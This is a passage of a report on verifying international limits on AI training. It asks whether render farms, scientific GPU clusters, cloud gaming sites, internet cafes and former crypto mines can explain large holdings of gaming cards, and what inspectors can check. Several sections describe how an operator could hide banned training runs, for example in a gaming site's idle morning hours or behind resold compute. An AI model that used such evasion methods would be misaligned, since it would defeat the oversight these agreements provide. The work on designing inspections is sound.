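Some renderers split one scene across several cards. In *Data Parallel Path Tracing in Object Space*, Wald and Parker (2022) rendered an island from Disney's film *Moana* on eight workstation cards in four machines. Each machine held only part of the scene, and the program passed rays between them over 10-gigabit Ethernet. The scene has 41 billion triangles, counting every repeated plant and rock, and it used up to 25 GB of GPU memory. Heavy traffic between machines, though unusual for rendering, therefore doesn't prove that an operator is training a model.

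### What real farms own

Few operators publish card counts, and those published are small. RENDER4YOU, a commercial farm, advertises up to 150 GPUs with 12 GB of memory and 100 with 24 GB, and lists the RTX 2080 Ti, 3090 and 4090 among its models. The GPUs share a gigabit network with up to 350 dual-processor CPU machines. Super Renders Farm leases dedicated fleets to studios, and its guide to them uses 20 RTX 5090s as the standard example. Another guide describes a fleet of 20 machines that get their files through an encrypted internet tunnel and a caching server run by the company. At the company's usual two cards per machine, that fleet would have 40 cards, the most that Rahman's memory limit would allow if it counted gaming cards' memory.

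Even RENDER4YOU's 250 cards would be subject to monitoring under the MIRI draft. If they were all RTX 5090s, they would amount to about 53 H100-equivalents, above the limit of 16, and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven months at the Tsinghua group's rate.

Some businesses that call themselves render farms don't control what their cards are used for. iRender's *Cloud Rendering Service* rents out whole servers with one to eight high-end cards, such as the RTX 4090, which customers operate by remote desktop. Cloud4Y's *GPU Render Farm* page offers its servers for both image rendering and AI training. The operator of such a farm may honestly but wrongly believe that its customers are rendering.

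A studio's demand for rendering depends more on delivery dates than on the time of year. Massed Compute's *VFX Rendering* offers studios a single GPU for early tests and a cluster for the final push, sized to the shot list and the deadline. If a studio owned enough cards for its busiest month, many would sit idle in other months, so it makes sense to own fewer and rent the rest. Public figures on the size of these swings are scarce. The swings matter to an inspector because a gap between two films could easily last long enough for a thousand cards to finish a run at the MIRI draft's upper limit.

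Distributed services report much larger numbers. The Render Network pays GPU owners in cryptocurrency to render other people's scenes. Disruption Banking reports that the network has up to 5,600 active machines and has rendered 68 million frames since its launch. It gives a monthly output of about 1.5 million frames, while BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, gives an average of 2.1 million. Disruption Banking also reports that about 35% of all frames were rendered in 2025, which is roughly two million a month and closer to the higher figure.

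Rendering 2.1 million frames a month would keep 19 cards busy at Super Renders Farm's median of 24 seconds a frame, or about 2,900 if each frame took an hour. The true number is probably between these, in which case many of the 5,600 machines are idle much of the time.

In April 2026 the network also voted to add Salad, a service that runs on about 60,000 idle gaming PCs. BlockEden.xyz reports that Salad expects about $4.3 million in revenue from the arrangement's first year, or $72 per PC. That is plausible income for people who rent out a computer while they sleep. But Super Renders Farm measured an RTX 5090 drawing about 370 watts while rendering. At that rate, a card rendering all year would use about 3,200 kilowatt-hours, which costs more than $72 almost anywhere. A warehouse owner who claims to live off such a network should therefore have records of payments far above the average.

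### What a rendering business leaves behind

A genuine render farm produces records as it operates. Its scheduler logs when each task started and ended, and the result. Super Renders Farm used its logs to report that one machine completed 99.6% of nearly 4,900 tasks in 51 days. The Cycles renderer also logs peak memory use for each job. The farm has customer accounts, invoices, and records of uploads and downloads. Chaos and Maxon, the makers of V-Ray and Redshift, publish lists of partner farms, so anyone can check the partner status that Super Renders Farm advertises. A visual effects studio has contracts, artists, rejected versions of shots and eventually a film credit.

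Honest businesses can lack some of this evidence too. RENDER4YOU deletes projects seven days after they finish, so an inspector who arrived a month after a project finished would not find its scene files. Blender and its renderer, Cycles, are free, so a farm that uses only Cycles may have no renderer licence bills.

A task count can also mislead. If each of those 4,900 tasks had been a single frame of median length, the machine's two cards would have worked for about 16 hours in 51 days. The real figure was surely higher, because tasks may contain several frames and a few slow frames can take longer than hundreds of quick ones. An inspector would need the total hours of GPU work to account for a card's time.

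### Why some science runs well on gaming cards

Molecular dynamics, which simulates how the atoms of a protein or a material move, is the standard scientific use of gaming cards. At each step the program calculates the forces on every atom, mostly from its neighbours, and moves each atom slightly. A step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond takes about 500 million steps. Within each step, a card's thousands of cores can work on different atoms at the same time.

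These calculations tolerate low precision. Single precision stores a number in 32 bits, enough for about seven significant digits, and double precision uses 64 bits for about sixteen. The formulas for the forces are approximations whose errors are far larger than the seventh digit. Programs can calculate individual forces in single precision and add them up in a more exact format. The developers of Amber, a widely used molecular dynamics package, have validated GeForce cards for it, partly by checking that a given model of GPU produces the same results from the same input every time. This repeatability would also let an inspector rerun a declared job and compare the output.

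*Best bang for your buck* (2015) tested machines with GROMACS, another such package, and found that adding GeForce gaming cards raised performance per unit of cost two to three times. Adding NVIDIA's Tesla data-centre cards left it almost unchanged, because they cost so much more. Kutzner, Páll and colleagues (2019), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, confirmed the advantage of consumer cards over CPU-only machines with newer software. They also found that putting recent GPUs into old machines gave essentially the same performance as buying new ones. A laboratory with ageing servers full of gaming cards may have acted on these findings.

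Many simulations also need no links between cards. Exxact's *AMBER 24 GPU Benchmarks on NVIDIA GeForce, RTX, and Data Center GPUs* (2025) tests one GPU at a time because a single Amber simulation gains nothing from a second. A machine with eight cards can run eight simulations at once, such as one for each of eight drug candidates. But a doctoral student at Purdue University needs a cluster to simulate how niobium fails under sudden strain, because the model has more than 400 million atoms.

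Gaming cards are a poor choice for work that needs double precision (64-bit arithmetic). Single precision keeps about seven digits, which is too few for calculations that take a small difference between two large numbers or let rounding errors build up over many steps. Much of quantum chemistry and some engineering simulation need double precision. An RTX 5090 runs 64-bit arithmetic at about a twentieth of the speed of an H100, so 10,000 of the gaming cards would match about 470 H100s while using about 17 times as much electricity. An operator that declared such work for a large holding would have to explain why it made such an odd purchase. The choice is less odd for a small group using cards it already has. For example, GPUGRID's *News archive* (2024) announced a test of quantum chemistry on volunteers' GPUs.

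Gaming cards have other drawbacks for science. Microway's *Comparison of NVIDIA GeForce GPUs and NVIDIA Tesla GPUs* reports that the company's technicians regularly find memory errors on consumer cards, and that NVIDIA's warranty excludes use in data centres and commercial clusters. Microway has an interest in reporting these drawbacks because it sells the more expensive cards, but NVIDIA sets the warranty terms. Buyers who ignore those terms may just be trying to save money.

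### GeForce clusters and volunteer projects

Some universities run clusters of gaming cards, with four to eight cards per machine. NHR@FAU (2025), a computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, tested Amber on a cluster called TinyGPU, where some machines have eight RTX 3080s and others have four RTX 2080 Tis. The centre also runs a separate cluster, Alex, with professional A40 and A100 cards. Many other universities use no gaming cards. Wichita State University's *System Description* lists 36 GPUs, none of them GeForce.

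A status page from a multimedia laboratory in Taiwan (NTU CMLab, 2026) showed a machine with six RTX 3090s. At one moment on 11 April 2026, one card was running at 99%, three were empty, and two were idle but held more than 18 GB of data in memory. The page names the user and program on each busy card, but every program was listed as "python", a name that could cover almost any kind of work.

Volunteer projects have assembled far more cards than any of these clusters. Folding@home divides protein simulations into work units that home computers can run separately. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, report that it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months of 2020. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores, with a combined speed of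 at least 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The machines contacted the project's servers only at the start and end of each work unit, which took from tens of minutes to a few days. Such infrequent contact is enough for independent simulations but not for ordinary AI training.

GPUGRID, a smaller project at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, had 3,825 recently active computers on 9 December 2024, according to its *Server status* (2024). The project's count in May was 2,910. Its computing speed rose by more than 80% over the same period, probably because the added computers were fast or the existing ones ran for more hours.

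The cards in volunteer computing projects belong to thousands of people, so the projects' totals don't explain a warehouse of cards with one owner. That owner could claim to donate the warehouse's computing, but the projects publish scores that would expose a false claim. In April 2026, a Folding@home statistics page listed an average of 34 million points a day for an NVIDIA RTX 5090. A donor with 5,000 of them should earn about 170 billion points a day.

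Scientific clusters also usually leave good records. The queueing system logs who ran what and for how long, simulations produce large files of atomic positions, and grants and papers name the people and methods. Zimmerman and colleagues put all their data and models online. But papers can appear a year or more after the computing, so a new project may have only its files to show.

### Lawful AI work in studios and laboratories

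A declaration that a farm does rendering "and no AI" would nearly always be false. About 83% of the Cycles jobs on Super Renders Farm's RTX 5090 machine used an AI denoiser, a neural network that removes the grain left when a frame is rendered with relatively few light paths. The share was almost the same on the company's older cards. The network arrives already trained, so the farm uses it for inference, which runs briefly at the end of a frame or between passes.

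Studios also use AI for other work. NVIDIA's *Visual Effects Multiplier* describes how Wylie Co., an effects studio that worked on *Dune*, moved nearly everything to GPUs, including AI that removes wires from shots. Some techniques require training a new network for each job. For example, a neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns the appearance of one real place from photographs and can then draw it from new angles, so every new place requires a new training run. *Radiant Foam Rendering on a Graph Processor* describes two systems for large scenes, Block-NeRF and Mega-NeRF, which divide a scene into regions and train a separate network for each. Hundreds of small training jobs in a visual effects company's queue might therefore come from reconstructing a city.

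The Render Network also sells AI computing as a service. The Render Foundation, which supports the network, lists both AI and rendering among its operations. Notes of a talk on Solana Compass describe a new brand, Dispersed, that runs generative AI models on the same GPUs that render frames. The notes are machine-generated, so they are weak evidence for the details, but they match the foundation's description.

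Laboratories now use AI within the simulations themselves. Standard molecular dynamics uses fixed formulas for the forces between atoms, which are fast but crude. Quantum chemistry is much more accurate but far slower. A machine-learned force field is a compromise between the two. Researchers run quantum calculations on a sample of atomic arrangements, train a neural network to predict the resulting energies and forces, and then simulate with the network. On 9 December 2024, 873 of the 2,545 tasks in progress at GPUGRID were free-energy calculations with neural networks. They took 11.5 hours on average, compared with 45 minutes for the project's ordinary simulations, so they probably used well over a third of its computing time.

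An agreement can allow such work if it limits the size of each training run. Eight RTX 5090s that train a force field for a week perform about 10²¹ FLOP at the Tsinghua group's rate, a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. A ban on all training would prohibit this laboratory's work and the effects company's work on its city. Inspection is harder under a size limit, because signs of AI work are no longer suspicious in themselves. Inspectors have to find out how large the training was and whether many small jobs were parts of one model.

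### How large a holding each use can explain

Two estimates in NVIDIA's post on Wylie Co. put a rough upper limit on the computing that film rendering needs. A single animated feature can take more than 300 million CPU core-hours, and the world's photorealistic effects and stylized animation take nearly 10 billion a year. By the textbook's peak speeds, an RTX 3090 does the work of about 300 CPU cores. Super Renders Farm found the RTX 5090 about three times as fast as cards of the RTX 3090's generation, so one RTX 5090 does the work of roughly 900 cores.

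On that basis, one animated feature takes about 330,000 card-hours, or four and a half months on 100 cards. The world's yearly total would take about 1,300 cards running nonstop. This estimate is crude because peak speeds are a poor guide to rendering, many film scenes don't fit on a gaming card, and directors tend to ask for more when hardware is faster. It also leaves out architecture, advertising and product pictures. Even if the conversion is too low by a factor of five, about 6,500 cards could render the world's effects and animation. A company that says it needs 5,000 for films is claiming to do most of that work, so inspectors should be able to find its customers easily.

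Scientific computing has no such limit on the number of GPUs it can use. Folding@home used 280,000, and a group with more cards can always run longer simulations or test more molecules. The practical limit is money. A thousand RTX 5090s cost about $5 million at 2026 prices, before servers and electricity. An institution with that much to spend will often prefer cards with error correction and fast double precision, because they serve more of its researchers.

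The last column of the table is a judgement from these figures and from the documented holdings, for one owner at one site.

| Claimed use | Documented holdings | What the use can plausibly explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studio with its own cards | Leased fleets of 20 cards or 20 machines | Dozens; a few hundred for a studio that makes animated features |
| Commercial render farm | 250 cards at RENDER4YOU | Hundreds; one or two thousand with customers to match |
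| Supplier to a distributed network | 5,600 machines on the Render Network and 60,000 at Salad, with many owners | A few cards, or more with payment records |
| University or institute | Machines with four to eight GeForce cards | Dozens; a few hundred at a large centre |
| Donor to a volunteer project | 280,000 GPUs at Folding@home's peak, with many owners | A few cards, or more with a matching public score |

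Studios have little reason to publish their hardware, so larger private farms may exist. A holding above these ranges is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, not proof of cheating. A holding within them could still be used for forbidden training. The 330,000 card-hours that would render an animated feature could instead supply about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP of training. That is below the level the MIRI draft bans but 25 times the level at which a run needs approval, and a studio with 100 cards could complete the training in the months between two films.

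## Cloud gaming services and internet cafes

Cloud gaming services run games on their own graphics cards and stream live video to players, who need only a screen, a controller and a good internet connection. Internet cafes serve players in person, with a card in the computer at each seat or, increasingly, with cards in a machine room some distance away. A render farm's customers can wait until morning for their frames, but players need the picture to change almost as soon as they press a key. Both businesses therefore need enough cards for their busiest evening, and many of those cards sit idle for much of the day.

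### From key press to picture

Lyu, Madanapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Network Anatomy and Real-Time Measurement of Nvidia GeForce NOW Cloud Gaming*, recorded the network traffic between players and NVIDIA's streaming service. When a player picks a game, their device measures its connection to regional, city and individual servers in turn, and the service assigns one. The device then sends between 11 and 267 packets of keyboard and mouse input a second, depending on how actively the person plays.

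On the server, the game computes the effect of each input and the card renders a new frame, usually 60 times a second. Sending uncompressed full-HD frames at that rate would take about 3 gigabits per second. A video encoder, a separate circuit on the card, reduces this to about a hundredth, partly by storing only what has changed since the previous frame. Lyu and colleagues measured peaks of 23 to 35 megabits per second for this kind of video. At 30 megabits per second, each frame is sent as about 43 packets, and a small packet at the end marks the frame as complete. The player's device then decodes and displays the frame. NVIDIA (2025) advertises as little as 30 milliseconds between a click and the change on screen.

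Some of the rendering is AI inference. NVIDIA's DLSS software draws a frame at low resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the missing detail, and it can also generate whole frames. HardverFokusz.hu's *DLSS 4.5 vezérlők érkeztek a GeForce NOW-ba* (2026) reports that GeForce NOW's top subscribers can now multiply their frame rate by up to four. At that maximum, the game itself draws only one frame in four. If the network also quadruples the number of pixels in each of those frames, it produces fifteen of every sixteen pixels the player sees. *GeForce NOW adds full DLSS 4.5 support for hundreds of games* (Andreadis, 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced DLSS 4.5 for more than 100 streamed games.

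### What a site needs

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 1,000 kilometres between player and server, and less in practice because cables bend and routers add delay. Cloud gaming sites therefore tend to be in or near large cities. TweakTown's *NVIDIA has begun rolling out GeForce RTX 5080 SuperPODs for GeForce NOW* lists the first six sites to get NVIDIA's newest servers as San Jose, Los Angeles, Chicago, Newark, Paris and Frankfurt. Shunwang Technology (顺网科技), a Chinese company that streams games to internet cafes, offers three grades of service with delays of 1, 3 and 15 milliseconds, according to its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026). If the 1-millisecond delay is for the round trip, the servers must be within 100 kilometres of the cafe. A warehouse far from any city, where electricity is cheap, would be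 an unusual site for such a business.

Because a gaming site has to be close to its players, they mostly live in the same time zone and play at the same hours. A render farm in Frankfurt can run jobs from Tokyo at night, but a gaming site there can't use those hours to serve players in Tokyo, because the two cities are more than 9,000 kilometres apart and the signal would need at least 90 milliseconds for the round trip. The site has to own enough cards for its local evening, and many of them will be idle the next morning.

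The number of cards depends on how the operator divides them. The simplest method is to give each player a whole card. *基于云网吧GPU算力业务技术研究* (古, 陈 and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from China Mobile's engineering institute that does this because dividing cards with software causes problems in some games. The paper reports that the design is compatible with 99% of PC games. Other services let two or more players share a large card. A site with 5,000 simultaneous players might therefore own 5,000 cards, or 2,500 if two players share each one.

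Whichever method the operator chooses, the video has to leave the building. At 30 megabits per second each, 5,000 players need:

5,000 × 30 megabits per second = 150,000 megabits per second, or 150 gigabits per second

Over a four-hour evening, that adds up to about 270 terabytes. Training sends very little out of a site by comparison. A finished model with 2 billion parameters is about 4 GB at two bytes per parameter, and would pass through the same connection in a fifth of a second.

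Thirty megabits per second is on the high side for an average. *Games Are Not Equal* (Wang, Lyu and Sivaraman, 2025) found that most GeForce NOW sessions used 10 to 25 megabits per second, though the most demanding exceeded 65. At 10 to 25 megabits per second each, 5,000 players would need 50 to 125 gigabits per second. An older study, *A Network Analysis on Cloud Gaming* (2020), measured up to 45 megabits per second for GeForce NOW and Google's now-closed Stadia, but never more than 13 for Sony's PS Now. Inspectors can still use these rates for a rough test. A site that claims 5,000 players but never sends out more than 5 gigabits per second has at most about 500, unless their picture quality is very poor.

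But traffic well below what the cards could support does not prove cheating. Scarr (2026), in *Why More GPUs Don’t Always Mean More Cloud Gaming Capacity*, explains that a new card adds a playable session only if the server also has enough processor power and memory to run the game. Spare cards in one city do little for players in another.

### Gaming cards or server cards

The best-known service, GeForce NOW, advertises "RTX 5080-class" graphics, but heise's *GeForce Now gets RTX-5080 equivalent and new AMD Ryzen Threadripper* reports that its servers contain no real GeForce cards. The earlier generation used the L40G, a server card built on the same chip as the RTX 4090. heise suggests that the newer generation uses the RTX Pro 6000, a server card with 96 GB of memory, shared between two players. This would fit NVIDIA's figure of 48 GB per player, three times what a real RTX 5080 has.

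Scarr (2026) reports in *Amazon Quietly Upgrades Amazon Luna Servers With NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that Amazon's streaming service, Luna, moved to Blackwell chips in November 2026. NVIDIA uses the name Blackwell for gaming cards, server graphics cards and AI accelerators, so the name doesn't identify which type Luna uses. Microsoft built Xbox Cloud Gaming on server versions of its own consoles. Shadow rents out a complete Windows PC rather than a list of games, so its customers can install other software. Boosteroid, another streaming company, now also discusses large AI clusters under the name Boosteroid NeoCloud, according to Scarr's article on capacity, but this doesn't show that it uses the same cards for both gaming and AI.

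GeForce NOW runs on server graphics cards, so it is a poor comparison for an operator trying to explain a warehouse of GeForce cards. Server graphics cards can also train models, as the LLMQ tests on the L40S showed, so inspectors still need to check a site that uses them if the agreement covers those cards.

Gaming cards are more common in Chinese cloud gaming, largely because they are cheap. In *云游戏大潮将起，公司具备独特优势*, a broker's note with forecasts for 2020 to 2022, 李 estimated that consumer cards were a quarter of the price of commercial ones and expected idle computers in internet cafes to supply 60 to 70% of the computing for Shunwang's cloud games. Shunwang told investors that the computing power in its local machine rooms was consumer-grade and that it planned to combine it with enterprise-grade hardware, according to Gelonghui, a financial news service.

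### Internet cafes and esports hotels

China had 122,600 internet cafes, esports venues and esports hotels (hotels with gaming computers in the rooms) at the end of 2025, according to industry association figures in Shunwang's report. If these venues averaged 50 computers each, which is only a guess, they would hold about six million graphics cards, more than any single buyer could gather unnoticed. South Korea has similar venues called PC bangs, where customers pay by the hour.

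A traditional internet cafe owns a modest number of cards, but many ordinary cafes could still be near or above the limit in the MIRI draft, which corresponds to 48 to 160 gaming PCs.

Cafe computers are easy to put to other work. Many cafes are "diskless", meaning every computer loads its software from a shared copy on a server, so changing that copy changes every seat. QSHash's *Internet Cafe Extra Revenue* advertises cryptocurrency mining software to cafe owners on this basis. Its recommended settings start mining when a computer is idle and stop as soon as a game opens or someone touches the mouse. A cafe could distribute training software the same way, though training one model across the seats would be harder than mining because the computers would need to exchange much more data.

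The newer arrangement moves the cards out of the cafes. Each seat still has a screen, a keyboard and a small device that decodes video, but the games run in a machine room that serves several cafes. China's Ministry of Culture and Tourism is promoting trials of such cloud services for the industry. In the design by 古 and colleagues, the same cards serve cafes, rendering customers and people who rent a cloud PC at home, which raises the cards' use by 50%. Moving the cards also concentrates them in one place. Twenty cafes of 40 seats might each stay below a registration limit, but a single machine room serving all of them would be well above it, unless it needed far fewer cards because the cafes were never all full at once.

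### Shunwang: one network for games and AI

Shunwang is a listed company in Hangzhou that began with software for managing internet cafes. It says its main products cover more than 70% of China's esports venue market. It also runs a cloud network of more than 350 machine rooms in nearly 200 cities, with a capacity of 58,000 channels (路), where a channel normally means one simultaneous stream. The network serves almost 860,000 terminals, or about fifteen per channel, which is possible only because most are idle at any given moment.

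Shunwang confirms that it sells the idle capacity for AI. Its report describes its scheduling software as a way to put the esports industry's idle computing power to use, including for AI. The software allocates the same pool by time of day and can divide it among cloud esports, AI inference, film rendering and scientific computing. Customers include design firms that would otherwise buy workstations and universities that want cheap inference. Shunwang also rents out an "AI cloud computer" that comes with the DeepSeek and Qwen models and tools for making pictures, video and music.

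All of this is lawful, and it is the clearest example of a business using a network's capacity, built for games, to do other work. The AI work in the report is inference, which an agreement on training would probably permit. But a customer who rents cards directly may be free to train on them.

The public accounts don't show how the cards are used. Shunwang's cloud business earned 58.2 million yuan in the first half of 2026, about a tenth of the company's revenue, and the report gives a single figure for games, AI and everything else. That is about 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) per channel for the six months. At the Tsinghua group's estimated rental rate for an RTX 5090, about 31 cents an hour, $140 would pay for two and a half hours of use a day. The figure could be low because the cards are much slower than an RTX 5090, because partners own many of them and keep part of the income, or because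 they sit idle most of the time. An inspector would need the scheduler's records to find out which.

顺网科技's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), the record of an investor question session, suggests that some cards may rarely be idle. An investor complained that the graphics cards on Shunwang's rental platform were nearly always fully booked and asked for more. The company answered that it kept adding capacity. This is one investor's impression, and the rental platform may use separate cards from the ones that stream games. If it uses the same cards, the company would have little idle time at night to explain.

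The average Shunwang machine room has about 166 channels. With one RTX 5090 per channel, it would amount to about 35 H100-equivalents, more than twice the limit in the MIRI draft. With ordinary cafe cards, it would be close to the limit. Under the draft agreement, a company like Shunwang could have to register hundreds of sites. A dishonest operator of a similar network would also have what Rahman's distributed training method requires: many modest sites under central control with good connections between them.

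### Why idle hours make good cover

A gaming service must own enough cards for its busiest hour, so it can truthfully say that it needs all of them even though many are idle every morning. A company that rendered films for only fourteen hours a day, by contrast, would need to explain why its cards were idle for the other ten.

Good public figures on hourly demand are scarce, so the player numbers in the table are assumptions. They describe a site with 5,000 RTX 5090s, with each player using one GPU.

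| Time | Players | Video leaving the site | Free card-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 a.m. to noon | 1,500 | 45 gigabits per second | 35,000 |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 3,000 | 90 gigabits per second | 12,000 |
| 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 5,000 | 150 gigabits per second | 0 |

The site has 47,000 free card-hours a day, 39% of the total. At the Tsinghua group's rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which would need approval under the MIRI draft, takes about 13,400 card-hours and could finish in one morning. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft would ban, would take about four weeks of free hours. Players would not notice either run, and evening traffic would be the same as an honest service's.

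The real figures would be worse for the evader. Streaming servers have good internet connections but don't need fast links to each other, and nobody has shown that this many gaming cards can train a model efficiently. The training software would have to save its progress and free each card as players arrived. Many services also use slower cards. But even if these problems made training five times slower, the larger run would take less than five months.

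Reselling idle hours makes the cover story even stronger. An operator whose cards are supposed to be idle at night would have to explain heavy electricity use during those hours, but one that sells the hours to rendering and AI customers already has an explanation. Readings from the cards themselves might eventually distinguish these uses, though published tests of such methods have so far left out streamed games.

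### What outsiders can check

A cloud gaming service is difficult to fake because a real one involves many people outside the company. A service with 5,000 simultaneous players, each paying GeForce NOW's top price of $19.99 a month, would bring in about $100,000 a month even if it had no other subscribers. With fifteen subscribers for every simultaneous player, matching the ratio of terminals to channels at Shunwang, it would bring in about $1.5 million. A service that claims thousands of players should also have reviews, complaints and customers whom an inspector can question.

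A cloud gaming service also needs the cooperation of game publishers. In August 2025, GeForce NOW had more than 2,300 games ready to play, and members could install about 2,200 more whose publishers had enabled streaming. An inspector can ask a publisher whether it has an agreement with the operator. Some publishers may also be able to see the gaming activity itself. Shunwang has built an anti-cheating system for cafes with Tencent, which publishes many of China's most popular games, and Shunwang's billing software registers customers under their real names. These records would probably be harder to forge than the operator's own, since another company holds some of them.

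Internet providers can detect cloud gaming in their network traffic and identify some of the games being played. In their laboratory, Lyu and colleagues identified GeForce NOW sessions with 100% accuracy from the sizes of a connection's first few packets, without reading the encrypted contents. Wang and colleagues worked inside the network of a provider that hosts GeForce NOW servers, and identified which of thirteen popular games a player had started. Each game opens with its own animation, so they could distinguish the games by the sizes and timing of the video packets in the first five seconds. Their results matched the servers' own logs more than 95% of the time. They ran the system for three months on hundreds of thousands of sessions, and it could also detect whether someone was playing, watching or waiting.

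An operator that filled its connection with meaningless data to fake a busy evening would not produce the right traffic patterns. Streaming real games to automated players in thousands of separate homes would be more convincing, but it would keep most of the operator's cards busy with games, leaving few for the use it was trying to hide.

Traffic measurements are less useful for checking cafes. If the cards are under the desks, no game video leaves the building, and an ordinary online game needs only 100 to 200 kilobits per second. A cafe with 200 players would therefore generate about as much traffic as one or two cloud gaming users. When a machine room streams to cafes, the video may travel over private fibre, as in the trial that 古 and colleagues describe, and only the company that runs the fibre can measure it.

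These checks can show that an operator serves players, and roughly how many at each hour. They work best in the evening, but forbidden training would most likely happen in the morning. Inspectors can't tell an idle card from a training card by its video output then, because neither sends any. The operator therefore has to show that its cards were idle during those hours or say whose work they did. If it resells that computing time, as Shunwang does, the inspector also has to find out what its customers ran.

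## Former cryptocurrency mines

Unlike rendering and game streaming, cryptocurrency mining needs no customers, because a miner receives coins for running the cards. Until September 2022, this was a convincing reason to own almost any number of gaming GPUs. Then Ethereum, the main currency mined with them, stopped paying miners, and for more than three years a large working GPU mine made little financial sense. In spring 2026, a new coin made mining profitable again, and mining it involves the same kind of arithmetic as AI models use.

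### Why miners bought gaming cards

A cryptocurrency is digital money recorded in a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In currencies that use proof of work, computers compete to add the next block of transactions. Each one guesses a number, runs it through a fixed function and checks whether the result falls below a target. The first to succeed receives new coins. The software adjusts the target to keep blocks arriving at a steady pace, so each new graphics card reduces the income of all the others.

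Bitcoin miners use specialized chips (ASICs) that can do nothing else. Ethereum's mining function, Ethash, made such chips much less attractive because it depends on memory. For each guess, a card reads 64 randomly chosen 128-byte pieces of a table, and the content of one piece determines where to read next. By 2022 the table took up about 5 GB, far too much to store on the processor. Each guess therefore requires reading about 8 KB from the card's memory, and memory bandwidth sets the speed. An RTX 3090 reads 936 GB a second, enough for about 114 million guesses a second. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) measured 120 million a second on a card with tuned memory, running a nearly identical function.

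Gaming cards offered this memory bandwidth cheaply, and miners bought so many that NVIDIA designed some models to mine Ethereum slowly. This demand ended on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to proof of stake in an upgrade called the Merge. Owners who lock up coins as a deposit now add the blocks, which takes very little computation.

### How many cards were mining

Nobody kept a register of mining cards, but their number can be estimated by dividing the whole network's guesses per second by the speed of a typical card. The network's rate can be roughly calculated from the target, and *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 873.93 trillion guesses per second on 7 September 2022.

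McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, a study later updated to cover the Merge, used benchmarks from miners to estimate the typical card. The median card reported drawing 109 watts, and by the time of the Merge typical hardware made about 0.48 million guesses a second per watt. Together these figures give about 52.3 million guesses a second per card:

873.93 trillion ÷ 52.3 million ≈ 16.7 million cards

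The result depends heavily on how old the cards were. About 9 million would have been enough if all were RTX 3080s, compared with 32 million if all were AMD RX 590s, the 2018 card that *Green NFTs* (2022) uses as its representative miner. McDonald also checked statistics from HiveOS, software that monitors mining machines, and found a less efficient mix of cards in late 2021, which would imply about 24 million. Tom's Hardware guessed closer to 20 million. Some Ethereum ASICs were also mining, which would lower all of these numbers, but 15 to 25 million seems a fair range. Hashrate Index (2022), a mining data service, valued the hardware at about $8 billion. That is around $480 a card if there were 16.7 million, a plausible price for used cards that year.

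Most miners were small, but some were large companies. McDonald reports that Hut 8, a Canadian mining company, spent $30 million on new GPUs in 2021, and estimates that this bought between 20,000 and 60,000 of them. At the time, mining alone could explain a holding of that size.

### Inside a GPU mine

Ethereum mines were built to hold as many GPUs as possible for as little money as possible. Miners mounted the GPUs on open metal racks so air could flow between them, and ran them at constant power day and night. McDonald found that most of the network's computing came from machines with about six GPUs. In a purpose-built machine, everything except the GPUs could use as little as 20 watts, enough for only the most basic processor.

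A riser cable typically connected each card to the motherboard through only one of the sixteen PCI Express lanes the card could use. One lane was enough because the card built the table needed for mining in its own memory and then exchanged only short messages. The computer also needed only a few gigabytes of main memory, a small drive and a household internet connection.

Training would run very slowly on a mining machine. A riser with one lane of third-generation PCI Express, a common standard in mines, carries about 1 GB a second. When training a 2-billion-parameter model, each card shares 4 GB of corrections at every step, which would take four seconds over the riser and an eighth of a second through a full fourth-generation slot. Between buildings, a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would need more than five minutes. Schultheis and Alistarh's method of keeping most of a model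 in main memory would not help, because mining machines have so little main memory.

The operator can keep the cards but has to replace most of what surrounds them.

| Part | Typical Ethereum mine | Machine for serious training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection to each card | One lane, through a riser | Eight or sixteen lanes |
| Processor and motherboard | The cheapest that will run the cards | Server parts with enough lanes for every card |
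| Main memory | A few gigabytes | Often 100 GB or more |
| Storage | A small drive | Several terabytes for a training text of 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Network between machines | Cheap switches | Fast network cards, cables and switches |

These purchases are useful evidence because mining doesn't need any of them. An inspector can look for the parts on the racks and in delivery records. The network is probably the best sign of a large training run, since a single machine used to render films might also need wide slots and plenty of memory. But a mine that becomes a lawful AI hosting business buys the same equipment, so the parts show that the owner could train models, not that it has broken an agreement. Failing to find them doesn't rule out training either, since the methods in Rahman's simulations could work with slower links between sites.

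Many old mining cards would be poor at training even in better machines. In November 2021, 45% of the GPUs in the HiveOS statistics were from AMD, and a third of those were RX 580s with 8 GB of memory and no dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication. RTX 3090s, which have 24 GB and do have such circuits (tensor cores), would be far more useful to an evader.

### What miners did with the cards

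Some miners moved to smaller coins at once. Kiffer and colleagues converted the activity on other networks to its Ethereum equivalent and found that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power had moved to those networks at the peak. More than five months later, at least 12% remained, or about 2 million cards if 16.7 million had been mining Ethereum. The mining pool f2pool (2022) estimated the day after the Merge that smaller coins could support about 20% of the GPU mining power in the longer term.

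The miners who stayed earned about an eighth as much for the same work. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts from people who kept mining as a speculation, to heat their homes or out of conviction. An active mine that lost money was therefore not proof of a cover story, although home heating would be an implausible explanation for a company with thousands of cards.

Other miners shut down altogether. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) reported an estimate that 20 to 30% had done so. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) described miners dumping cards on the second-hand market before the switch. Prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60% in the year to August 2022, according to Hashrate Index (2022). The fall gave owners a reason to sell quickly, but also to store cards and wait for a better price. No published count shows how many owners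 stored their cards.

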